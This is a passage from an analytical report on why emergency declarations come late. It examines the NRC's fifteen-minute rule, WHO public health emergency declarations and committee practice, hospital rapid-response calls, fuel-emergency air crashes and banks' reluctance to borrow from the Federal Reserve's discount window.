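| State and local authorities notified | 02:30 | 02:40 | 02:44 |
| NRC notified | 03:15 | 03:25 | 03:29 |

Only the first column complies with the rule. A plant using either of the others could record a perfect score because it starts the fifteen minutes later. The case for the earlier start is that people living nearby are exposed to the whole delay, and the plant controls how long it takes to confirm a reading and find its own shift manager. The alternatives have some merit, since it seems odd to time a decision from before the information was confirmed or before the declarer knew of it.

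Even the correct timeline is tight for the fastest accidents, because a major release could begin half an hour after the start. A plant that used its full allowance would be finishing its first calls to the state and counties at about that point. The design goal for alerting the public is about fifteen more minutes, which brings the time to 02:45, or 02:59 with the slowest clock in the table. These delays don't matter much in an accident that takes most of a day to develop. In the fastest accidents, the separate duty to declare promptly matters more than the limit itself.

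### Whether the limit has reduced delay

The 2011 rule gave inspectors a requirement to enforce, but it is harder to say whether crews now declare emergencies sooner. Violations are a poor guide. The NRC could penalise a bad classification before the rule existed, as it did at Oyster Creek in 2006. Since the rule took effect, some late declarations have been acceptable under the four conditions, so they would not be counted as violations. A violation for a faulty procedure may also involve no delay, because the plant may never have had an emergency while using that procedure.

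A rise in violations after the rule took effect could therefore mean that plants got slower, or that inspectors had begun checking when the clock started. A fall would be equally ambiguous. It would be more useful to compare the time from first indication to declaration in each real event before and after the rule, preferably with the tier and the type of criterion. Even this might not give a firm answer, because real emergencies are rare. The case for the rule rests mostly on its design, which disallows particular kinds of delay, and the rule should not yet be credited with a measured improvement.

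### The July 2026 proposal

The fifteen-minute limit is in Appendix E, the part of the regulations that sets detailed requirements for emergency plans. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would open section 50.160, an alternative to Appendix E and its companion standards, to any reactor. That section is currently open only to small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and non-power facilities.

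The limit would still apply to plants that stay with Appendix E. The NRC discusses changes to Appendix E on matters such as public alerting and evacuation estimates, but not to the time allowed for declaring an emergency. A plant that switched to section 50.160 would no longer be bound by Appendix E's limit, and would have a fixed number of minutes only if that section or the plant's own approved emergency plan imposed one. An existing plant would have to apply to the NRC for a licence amendment to switch.

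Some plants that keep Appendix E might also get more flexibility. The NRC would decide case by case how far certain parts of Appendix E apply to power reactors that have no emergency planning zone or whose zone ends at the site boundary. The zone is the area where authorities prepare to take protective action at once, and it now usually reaches about ten miles from a large reactor. The proposal would generally allow a zone of two to ten miles, and for reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power the zone would end at the site boundary.

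There is a sensible argument for varying the time limit in the same way. If a small reactor cannot release enough radioactivity to harm anyone beyond its fence within several hours, declaring an emergency in fifteen minutes protects its neighbours little better than declaring it in forty. The argument is weaker for a large reactor. Before 2011, under a voluntary goal, some plants did well in drills but still declared late in real events. Under a performance-based system that relies mainly on exercises, regulators could miss the same problem again.

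The NRC proposes to keep classification and notification among the standards that matter most for risk. Companies would still have to evaluate whether a change to that part of their plan made it less effective. But the NRC would drop the periodic review of the emergency programme by people with no direct responsibility for it, which it considers redundant now that its own inspectors oversee the plants. That review is one of the checks on the person who declares an emergency, who works for the plant's owner.

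Comments on the proposed July package closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different, narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the same executive order. The July package was therefore still pending, and power reactors under Appendix E still had fifteen minutes.

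## Declaring on expert advice: global health emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no deadline for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), whereas a shift manager at a US nuclear plant has fifteen minutes to declare an emergency. The Director-General normally consults an expert committee before deciding. The declaration took 350 days when Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, but two days from the laboratory result when a different Ebola virus appeared in the same region in May 2026.

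Much the same rules governed both declarations. They come from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, and they divide the work among the country with the outbreak, the committee and the Director-General.

### From an outbreak to a declaration

The country where an outbreak starts must detect and assess it. Under an annex to the Regulations, its health officials answer four questions: whether the event does serious harm to public health, whether it is unusual, whether the disease could well spread to other countries, and whether those countries could well restrict travel or trade in response. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to *Global Public Health Security*. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough. The country reports through a national focal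 point, an office that must be reachable day and night, according to Dolea (2023), who heads the WHO unit responsible for the Regulations.

A Director-General who thinks the event may be a PHEIC next consults the government of the affected country. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General can take the question to the committee and then decide without the government's consent. *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* stresses that the Director-General alone makes the final decision.

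The Director-General chooses the Emergency Committee from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country, which may also present its views to the committee. The members give nonbinding advice on whether the event is a PHEIC, what other countries should do about it and, later, when to end the declaration.

The criteria for declaring a PHEIC differ from the four questions for reporting. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may "potentially require a coordinated international response" (quoted in *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*). An event must meet all of these criteria, and none is numerical. A shift manager can compare a water level with a threshold, but deciding whether an event is "extraordinary"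 requires judgment.

Only the early steps have deadlines. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and 24 more to notify the WHO, followed by the 48-hour limit on reaching agreement. After that, the Director-General may convene the committee at any time, the committee may ask for more information and meet again, and no one has a deadline to decide. The process can be quick once someone starts it. The first committee, on H1N1 swine flu in April 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General declared a PHEIC the same day.

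The declaration is mostly a warning. It comes with temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice on matters such as screening and travel. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Youngmee Jee, who sat on the COVID-19 committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of declaring was to warn countries with weak health systems to prepare promptly.

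### Where the days went

The table gives the time from the first official report of each outbreak to the first committee meeting and to the declaration.

| Outbreak | First report | First committee meeting | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 (136 days) | 8 August 2014 (138 days) |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 (77 days) | 17 July 2019 (350 days) |
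| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 (22 days) | 30 January 2020 (30 days) |
| Mpox, worldwide | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 (47 days) | 23 July 2022 (77 days) |
| Mpox, central and east Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 (265 days) | 14 August 2024 (265 days) |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 (4 days) | 17 May 2026 (2 days) |

These totals are only roughly comparable because each count starts from a different kind of event. The count starts with the WHO's published notice for West Africa, the government's announcement for Congo in 2018, a report by the Wuhan health commission for COVID-19, and a British notification for mpox in 2022.

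The 2024 mpox figure is the most arbitrary, because mpox had been circulating in Congo for decades and the count starts from a WHO notice about a new pattern of spread there. Counting from late July 2024, when neighbouring countries that had never reported mpox began finding cases, would give about three weeks. The 2026 count starts from the laboratory result, although WHO staff in Africa describe earlier reports of four health workers dying within four days.

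In West Africa, almost the whole delay came before the committee existed. Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases by the time it met, according to *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020). The committee agreed within two days that the outbreak was a PHEIC. The emergency ended on 29 March 2016, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*. In Congo, the committee met much sooner but advised against a declaration three times, and 273 of the 350 days passed between its first meeting and the declaration. A deadline for convening the committee would therefore have helped in 2014 but done little in 2019. A deadline for its advice would have done little in 2014 and might not have helped in 2019 either, because the committee could still have advised against a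 declaration.

The COVID-19 committee had 15 members and met for two days in January 2020 without reaching a conclusion. It held a vote, which ended in a tie, apparently for the first time, according to Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020). It met again a week later and recommended declaring an emergency. Thirty days is fast compared with the other declarations in the table, but COVID-19 also spread much faster than Ebola. Countries had some warning before the declaration, because the WHO had sent every government details of the Wuhan cases on 5 January, as *Informing the pandemic response* recounts.

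### Mpox in 2022: overruling the committee

Mpox, then called monkeypox, causes fever and a painful rash. In May 2022 it began spreading between people in countries where it had rarely been seen. The committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring a PHEIC, though a few members disagreed. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the advice. At the time, 47 countries had reported about 3,000 cases.

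A month later, the count had passed 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. The committee met again on 21 July and still could not agree. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. The supporters thought the outbreak met all three criteria and expected further waves. The opponents pointed out that the disease was seldom severe and that most cases were in about a dozen countries. Nearly all the patients were men who have sex with men, and some members feared that a declaration would stigmatise these men and make them less willing to seek care.

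Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. He said the outbreak had spread rapidly around the world through new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well enough, and that it met the criteria. No Director-General had done this before without the committee's backing, but the Regulations allow it because the committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the decision.

The case shows that a split committee can delay a declaration in practice, even though it has no legal power to do so. Had Tedros sided with the minority in June, the declaration would have come 30 days earlier, but he would have been overruling a large majority on much thinner evidence. The Regulations give him the power to depart from expert advice but no guidance on the harder question of when to use it.

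### Ebola in 2026: declaring before the committee met

In May 2026, Tedros went further and declared a PHEIC before convening the committee. Congo's national laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, on 15 May, and he made the declaration early on Sunday 17 May. He told reporters on 20 May that it was the first time a Director-General had declared before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). He said he had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and had acted first because the need was urgent. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

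Earlier Directors-General could have used the same legal route whenever the government concerned agreed that there was an emergency. Under Article 12 of the Regulations, when the Director-General and the affected country agree on this, the Director-General asks the committee what countries should do about it. The committee's view on whether an emergency exists is essential only when the two disagree.

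WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the criteria one at a time. The event was extraordinary partly because so little was known about its size. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, clusters of people were dying in several districts, and at least four health workers had died, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the case count. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus. The disease had already spread internationally, since two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital. The outbreak needed international coordination to establish its extent and expand the response.

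The first version of the statement wrongly reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital. The WHO corrected this the same day, after a second test came back negative. The declaration stood because the rest of the evidence did not depend on that case. If the Director-General had waited until every test was confirmed, the WHO would have avoided the correction but declared the emergency later.

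Other declarations may take longer than two days. This virus had already crossed a border and killed health workers, it had no vaccine, and both governments cooperated. The response was also later than the two-day figure suggests. The virus had spread for some time before anyone identified it, and by the time of the declaration, Ituri province alone had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The delay was in detecting the outbreak, which has to happen before a Director-General can declare an emergency.

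WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that after the committee met on 18 August, Tedros found that the epidemic in Congo was still a PHEIC. WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations on 27 November, after another meeting.

### How committees have applied the criteria

Mullen and colleagues examined whether the committees had applied the three criteria as the Regulations state them. They collected the official statements from all 66 committee meetings between 2007, when the current Regulations took effect, and early 2020. For each statement, they recorded which criteria the committee had relied on and how it had worded them. They also noted other factors, such as an approaching mass gathering or gaps in knowledge about a virus.

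The meetings covered nine events. Six became PHEICs: H1N1 flu, polio, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, the 2018 to 2019 Ebola outbreak in Congo, and COVID-19. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever, and a smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo earlier in 2018.

The study found considerable inconsistency, and the committees often did not say which criteria they thought an event had met. When the Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016, its statement did not mention the risk of international spread, the need for a coordinated response or whether the event was extraordinary. Later that year, the yellow fever committee described a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against declaring.

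Committees also gave the same words different meanings:

- In the H1N1 and Zika outbreaks, ignorance about the virus helped to make the event extraordinary. The MERS committee met ten times about another new virus and never called it extraordinary, even after 186 people in South Korea caught it in 2015.
- Some committees treated a risk of international spread as enough, while others seemed to want cases on the far side of a border.
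- The annual pilgrimage to Mecca counted as a reason to continue the polio emergency, but the MERS committee did not count it as adding to the risk of spread.
- For H1N1, polio and West Africa, it was enough that the response needed international coordination. For the smaller Congo outbreak, the committee thought a declaration unnecessary because the existing response was already rapid and comprehensive.

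The study covers only what the committees published. A committee may have argued carefully about each criterion and then issued a vague summary, and Mullen and colleagues left out the press conferences, where chairs sometimes explained more. A third of the statements are about polio, and statements about the same event tend to repeat each other, so the sample is effectively nine cases. Still, governments have to act on the published reasons, and they can't tell what would change a committee's decision if it can't say which criterion an outbreak failed to meet.

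In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein analysed 101 statements. They found that committees now write in more detail and do more to justify their use of the three criteria. They also confirmed the earlier finding of inconsistency and called for a standard interpretation.

### The Congo dispute

The argument over the criteria was sharpest in June 2019, when the outbreak in eastern Congo was more than ten months old and infected people crossed into Uganda. On 14 June the committee called the event extraordinary, accepted that the Ugandan cases were international spread, and urged other countries to provide more money and support. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. The only criterion left was the need for a coordinated international response, although the committee had just asked other countries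 for something very similar.

The statements from this outbreak also record a long debate about how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences it might have. In July a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border, and the committee changed its advice.

David Fidler, an American expert on global health law, wrote an article about this controversy, *To declare or not to declare* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether declaring a PHEIC is fundamentally a technical or a political decision, and Zhang and Guo (2025) cite Fidler's article on this question in *To tier or not to tier*.

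If the decision to declare an emergency is technical, the Director-General compares the facts with the criteria, and the June refusal was an under-declaration. If the decision is political, the Director-General may declare an emergency when an outbreak meets the criteria but doesn't have to, and can legitimately ask first whether declaring would help.

Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* quotes Fidler, who describes the power to declare a global health emergency as radical in nature. Fidler attributes the controversy over this power to the public health, political and economic consequences of using it. The power is unusual because it lets one international official tell the world that a country's outbreak endangers its neighbours, even if that country's government disagrees.

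The text of the Regulations partly supports both sides. Opinio Juris argues that Article 48 limits the committee to the legal criteria, and Mullen and colleagues agree. But Article 12 gives the Director-General a longer list of factors to consider, including the risk of interference with international traffic. The 2026 declaration includes that risk among the factors Tedros assessed. On this reading, the committee's role is technical and the Director-General's is partly political.

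That seems the best way to make sense of the rules, and it makes the June 2019 advice look worse. If the members thought a declaration would do more harm than good, they could have advised that the outbreak met the criteria and left Tedros to weigh the harm and defend his choice in public. Instead, they seem to have advised that it didn't meet the criteria because they were worried about the consequences of a declaration.

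### Why declarations come late

Several different problems can delay a declaration, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Committees sometimes read the criteria more strictly than the wording requires. The definition requires only a risk to other countries and an event that may need coordination. At its first two meetings, the Congo committee saw a high risk of regional spread but thought the virus unlikely to travel beyond the bordering countries, and it never said whether a risk to those countries was enough. Mullen and colleagues argue that waiting for a disease to cross a border defeats the purpose of rules meant to prevent international spread. They want the WHO to write guidelines on each criterion and to put lawyers on the committees, which had never included an expert in global health law. Guidelines would cost little and would probably help with this problem.

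Missing data delayed the COVID-19 declaration. Participants at the first meeting asked the Chinese authorities for more information, according to Villarreal (2022). The MERS committee, which first met about ten months after the first notification, also delayed its advice to get more information. Waiting makes sense if the data will arrive soon and the disease spreads slowly. But a lack of information can equally be a reason to declare an emergency, as it was for H1N1, Zika and the 2026 outbreak. With a rule on how to treat missing information, each committee would not have to decide anew whether it justifies waiting or declaring.

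The fear of travel and trade restrictions is harder to deal with, because it is well founded. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries barred travellers from southern Africa within days. The country that reports promptly suffers the restrictions, while other countries get most of the benefit of the warning. Governments that expect this have a reason to report late or to play down an outbreak. The Regulations indirectly reflect this problem, since the risk of such restrictions is one of the four questions that decide whether a country must report.

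Restrictions can also make an outbreak worse. In its 2026 advice, the WHO urged every country to keep its borders open, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and make it harder to deliver staff and supplies. This advice is not binding. A country that goes beyond it is supposed to explain its health reasons, but the WHO cannot penalise the country if those reasons are poor.

Withholding a declaration may not protect countries from travel restrictions. Other countries imposed travel bans on South Africa on the news of the variant alone. There was no new declaration, because the COVID-19 emergency had already been in force for almost two years. Mullen and colleagues propose that the WHO deal with unjustified restrictions separately from the decision to declare, which is sound in principle. Until the WHO finds a way to do that, committee members will probably keep considering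 restrictions, whatever their terms of reference say.

Deference to the affected country is the explanation with the least direct evidence, partly because nobody writes it into a statement. It could still happen, because the Director-General relies heavily on the country's own information, has to consult its government, and will need its permission to send teams there afterwards. A government that doesn't want a declaration can delay it by supplying data slowly, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a real lack of data. Either could have happened in the early weeks of COVID-19. In 2026 the two governments supported a quick decision, and Tedros publicly thanked them for their frankness.

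The last problem is that for most of this period the Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or not declare one. After the COVID-19 declaration, Tedros complained about this and suggested an intermediate level. Without one, members who believed an outbreak deserved an intermediate alert had to vote for or against a PHEIC, and a committee of such members could easily split evenly, as the COVID-19 committee did.

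Of these explanations, fear of unintended consequences best fits the June 2019 refusal, probably together with the all-or-nothing choice. The committee's own statements mention that fear. A strict view of international spread cannot account for the refusal, because the committee had just accepted that such spread had occurred. Missing data is not a good explanation either, since health workers had been tracking the outbreak for ten months. In West Africa in 2014, there was no committee for the first 136 days, so its reading of the criteria cannot explain that part of the delay.

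### The case for committees

It would be easy to conclude from this record that the WHO should abolish the committees. Their defenders have three good points.

The Director-General is elected by the member states and runs an organisation that depends on their money. A powerful government might press for silence about its own outbreak or for an alarm about a rival's. Outside experts make this pressure easier to resist, and *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes the committee's advisory role as a safeguard for scientific independence. That safeguard depends on outsiders knowing who the advisers are. The WHO was at first reluctant to name the members of the H1N1 committee, and critics have complained about secrecy ever since.

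Legitimacy matters because the recommendations aren't binding. A health minister who has to close a border market or cancel a festival is more comfortable citing a panel of specialists than one official in Geneva. In 2026, Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people, and a government has to be able to explain a decision like that.

A committee can also prevent an alarm that would do economic damage for no benefit. The H1N1 pandemic turned out milder than many people had feared, and after facing a strong backlash, the WHO stopped tying national measures to its global flu phases. The refusal to declare an emergency over the smaller Congo outbreak in 2018 looks reasonable. The committee met once and thought, based on what its members could see at the time, that the response could bring the outbreak under control. The outbreak ended about eleven weeks after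 it began, though that does not prove the advice was right.

All three arguments support consulting a committee, but none requires consulting it before declaring. In 2026 the experts reviewed the Director-General's decision two days after he made it and could have told him he was wrong. Declaring first is risky because a wrong declaration is hard to reverse. Restrictions may outlast it, and a committee may be reluctant to contradict a public decision. Declaring first therefore suits fast-moving outbreaks where the affected government agrees. When the government objects, the Regulations sensibly require the Director-General to consult the committee first.

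Emergencies can also be slow to end. The polio committee first met in April 2014 and was still meeting in May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Polio is close to eradication, and the committee has argued that complacency now could waste decades of work. But after twelve years, an emergency declaration can hardly convey much urgency.

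Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, can now also declare a public health emergency of continental security. It did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, the day before the WHO declared a PHEIC. With two bodies able to declare, a slow committee at one doesn't stop the other from acting. But they may also disagree, and governments would then have to choose which to believe.

### A tier above the PHEIC

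Complaints about the all-or-nothing choice led many people to expect a lower tier. A panel reviewing the West African Ebola response had recommended one in 2015, and after COVID-19 some governments proposed a traffic-light system. A draft of the amendments to the Regulations included an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC, but negotiators removed it from the alert scheme. The amendments countries adopted on 1 June 2024 instead added a higher tier, the pandemic emergency.

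WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* define a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, be overwhelming their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The fourth is that the disease requires rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society. When the Director-General considers whether an event is a PHEIC, he also decides whether it is a pandemic emergency. In May 2026 Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

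Zhang and Guo think critics have underrated the new tier. Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, 41 days after he had declared a PHEIC. The word had no legal status under the Regulations then, yet a WHO review found that most countries substantially increased their response only after he used it. Giving the word a definition and a procedure should make it less confusing next time. In 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Once it is in force, a pandemic emergency would trigger arrangements for sharing vaccines, technology and pathogen samples.

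They are sceptical of a lower alert tier. The WHO already publishes outbreak news and updates governments through a restricted website, so they think the world usually gets early warning but fails to act on it. Even a full PHEIC did not bring fair access to mpox vaccines, and a weaker alert would presumably do less. They are also sceptical of regional alerts, which could fragment the global response and weaken countries' duty to help those in other regions.

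These are fair points about money, but a lower tier would also change the decision itself. Outbreak news goes out without anyone having to judge how serious the event is, while a formal lower tier would give a divided committee something to agree on. It might equally lead members to settle for the lower tier when they should have recommended a PHEIC. The lower tiers at nuclear plants work because each one sends particular people to particular posts. The draft early action alert offered only information and non-binding advice, so the negotiators may not have lost much by dropping it.

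The higher tier does little to prevent late PHEIC declarations. An event must qualify as a PHEIC before it can be a pandemic emergency, and the three criteria for a PHEIC are as vague as before, with no deadline for applying them. Under the amended rules, the 2019 committee on Congo would have faced the same question and had the same fears about declaring a PHEIC. Zhang and Guo quote critics who say the new tier changed nothing, and cite a 2024 article by Fidler for the complaint that it leaves the main disputes about PHEICs unresolved. The tier might even make matters worse, because if governments learn to treat a pandemic emergency as the signal to act, they may do less when a PHEIC is declared, as many did between January and March 2020.

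The new pandemic emergency tier could make a PHEIC easier to declare, because a PHEIC is no longer the WHO's highest alert and a Director-General can declare one while saying that the event is not a pandemic emergency. Tedros did this in 2026, in the first declaration since the amendments took effect in September 2025. But he gave the urgency of the outbreak as his reason for moving fast, and he would probably have declared a PHEIC under the old rules too. The new tier also does not apply everywhere. The United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported.

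## Why people who may declare an emergency hold back

Fear of the consequences probably kept the WHO's committee on Congo from recommending a declaration in June 2019. Nurses, pilots and bankers also hold back from calling for help. The best evidence comes from hospitals, because researchers can compare the vital signs nurses record for each patient with the staff's calls for help.

### Counting what nobody declared

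To measure under-declaration, researchers find every case that met the written criteria, using records that exist whether or not anyone declared an emergency. They then count how many of those cases led to a declaration in time.

Measuring how often people hold back requires counting emergencies as well as declarations. A hospital ward that called for emergency help 20 times last month may have had 22 patients who needed it, or 200. If the ward makes 30 calls next month, the staff may have become more willing to call, or the patients may have been sicker. The NRC's list of late declarations at nuclear plants also left out how many emergencies there had been.

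The MERIT trial, run in 23 Australian hospitals, shows that a count of calls can be misleading. It tested medical emergency teams, also called rapid response teams, in which doctors and nurses with intensive care skills come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. The criteria for calling one included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, and serious worry about the patient. The researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before.

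Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others, but the two groups had similar rates of the main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

Even that 30% is an incomplete measure, because it covers only patients who ended up in intensive care. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)* notes that nobody knows how many patients in the trial met the criteria and came to no harm. MERIT also found that the team attended 95% of the patients who had met the criteria and had a cardiac arrest, but this figure looks much better than it should because staff respond to an arrest anyway. According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests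 and medical emergency team calls*, staff in the hospitals with teams had not called the team before the arrest in 30% of cases.

Better records can also make a ward look worse. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff notice and report decline. One compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitors. The monitored wards recorded breathing rates far more often, 75% of the time against 17%, but also had more failures to call, 81% against 53%. This is probably at least partly because the monitors caught abnormal readings that the ordinary wards never wrote down.

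People may fail to call an emergency for reasons other than reluctance. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* separates failures to detect a problem, to record it and to act on it. Only a failure to act can be a decision to hold back.

### How often ward staff call

*Responding to medical emergencies* (Bucknall, Jones and colleagues, 2013) came closest to the ideal measurement. The study looked at one set of vital signs for each of 1,688 patients in ten hospitals that already had emergency teams. Fifty-five patients met their hospital's criteria for calling the team. The teams saw none of them within half an hour and only two within the next 24 hours. The ward manager had been told that each of these patients met the criteria, so failure to notice the readings can't explain this.

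The staff may still have been right to hold back for most of these patients. None had a cardiac arrest or an unplanned admission to intensive care during the study. Thirteen already had orders limiting their treatment, so an emergency team might have had little to offer them. The team saw at most two of the other 42. Patients who met the criteria died in hospital more often than the rest (9.1% against 2.6%), but Bucknall and colleagues attributed much of the difference to end-of-life care.

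Fifty-five patients are too few to show whether the missed calls were safe. None of the 55 had an arrest, but the true rate could still be about 5%. If a team can prevent some of those arrests, a 5% risk justifies many wasted visits.

Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, studied a tiered response system at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Nurses plotted vital signs on a chart with three coloured zones and instructions on whom to call for each. Staff could note on the chart that an abnormal reading was acceptable for a particular patient. The table covers the readings without such a note over the entire stays of 206 patients.

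| Whom the chart said to call | Readings that required a call | Share with no call |
|---|---|---|
| Senior ward nurse (lowest tier) | 1,706 | 77.5% |
| The patient's own medical team | 511 | 64.8% |
| Emergency team (highest tier) | 165 | 40.0% |

Staff skipped the lowest tier most often, although it required the least of anyone. Flabouris and colleagues suspect alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to overly frequent signals. The 206 patients had 3,440 abnormal readings, or about 17 each, including those staff had marked as acceptable. These percentages are based on readings, so one patient with a persistently fast pulse could account for many missed calls, but 68% of the patients had at least one missed call.

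The Adelaide chart also listed staff worry as a reason to call. Nurses recorded it only four times, and a call followed every time. This is very weak evidence that worry leads to calls, because a nurse who worries and decides not to call has no reason to write the worry down.

In the studies Difonzo reviewed, 21.4% to 57% of patients who met the criteria got a late call or none. At the hospital described in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, staff followed the whole escalation procedure in only 12 of 144 serious events. But monitoring was late in 81% of the events, so many of the failures began before staff had to decide whether to escalate.

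Late calls are associated with worse outcomes. In one study that Difonzo reviewed, 61.8% of patients with a delayed call died within 30 days, compared with 41.9% of those with a prompt one. The delay may have caused some of those deaths, but patients whose decline is hard to recognise may also get later calls and be more likely to die anyway.

### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, controllers in the New York area repeatedly held an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia in bad weather. During the third hold, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew reported that they could wait no more than five minutes, were running out of fuel, and could not reach Boston, their alternate airport. They did not declare an emergency. Their first attempt to land at Kennedy airport failed. When asked whether they had enough fuel, a pilot replied "I guess so, thank you very much", according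 to Aviation English's *Avianca Flight 052*. All four engines lost power as the plane came round for a second attempt, and it crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The crew had reason to know how little fuel they would have left. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) calculated that when the crew accepted another half-hour hold, they could expect to land with less than 30 minutes of fuel.

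The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for failing to communicate an emergency. It also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on that point, arguing that "Mayday" and "Emergency" were standard terms and that the pilots had failed to use them (quoted in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*).

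Hart was right that the words existed, but the crew may have thought they had already said enough. On the cockpit recording, the captain tells the first officer to report an emergency, and the first officer radios that they are running out of fuel. The accident is therefore weaker evidence of reluctance than people often assume. The controllers were told about the fuel but never got the formal declaration that would have required them to act.

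A 2016 crash in Colombia is a clearer case of holding back. A charter plane carrying a Brazilian football team ran out of fuel near Medellín, and 71 people died. Colombian investigators found that the crew knew how much fuel they had and had twice considered stopping to refuel (Creedy, 2016, *Football crash crew were aware of fuel status*). They told controllers about the shortage too late, even though one engine had already failed. Reporting it earlier would have drawn attention to their decision not to refuel, which may be one reason they waited.

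Neither accident shows how often pilots hold back. Investigators study the planes that crash, and may never learn of a crew that lands on its last few minutes of fuel without declaring an emergency. But the accidents show that people can hold back even when their own lives depend on speaking up, which is hard to explain by concern for reputation alone. The pilots probably also expected to land safely.

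### What banks paid to avoid asking for help

Banks' reluctance to ask for help can be measured in money, though it is only analogous to the reluctance to declare an emergency. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a lending facility called the discount window for sound banks that are short of cash. Banks avoid it if they think depositors or lenders would see a loan as a sign of weakness, and economists call this reluctance stigma.

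In December 2007 the Federal Reserve also began auctioning loans, hoping that banks would find it less embarrassing to borrow in a group. The same banks could borrow through the auctions or the discount window, with the same collateral. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) uses this overlap to measure stigma.

Suppose the window charges 5%. A bank that bids 5.4% at the auction may end up paying 5.2%, more than it would have paid at the window. If it bids 4.9% instead, it pays at most 4.9% if it wins, and it can still borrow from the window at 5% if it loses. The window was also more convenient, because banks got the money the same day and could repay early. A bank therefore had no reason to bid above the window's rate unless it wanted to avoid the window.

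More than half of the banks in the auctions bid above it between December 2007 and September 2008. About half of those did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so these bids were not just occasional mistakes. On average, banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra, or roughly $340,000 on a 28-day loan of $1 billion. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the premium rose to at least 1.43 points, or about $1.1 million on the same loan.

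The Federal Reserve did not publish the borrowers' names at the time, but the banks had some reason to fear being identified. The press had reported Deutsche Bank's use of the window in August 2007 by the next business day. Armantier and colleagues also found more stigma among banks outside New York, whose borrowing is easier to guess from the weekly regional totals. There was some evidence that banks worried more when the market already thought them weak, so the banks most likely to need help may also have been the most reluctant to ask for it.

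A bank that puts off borrowing may instead sell assets at fire-sale prices, which weakens the bank further and makes the financial system less stable (Liberty Street Economics, 2014).

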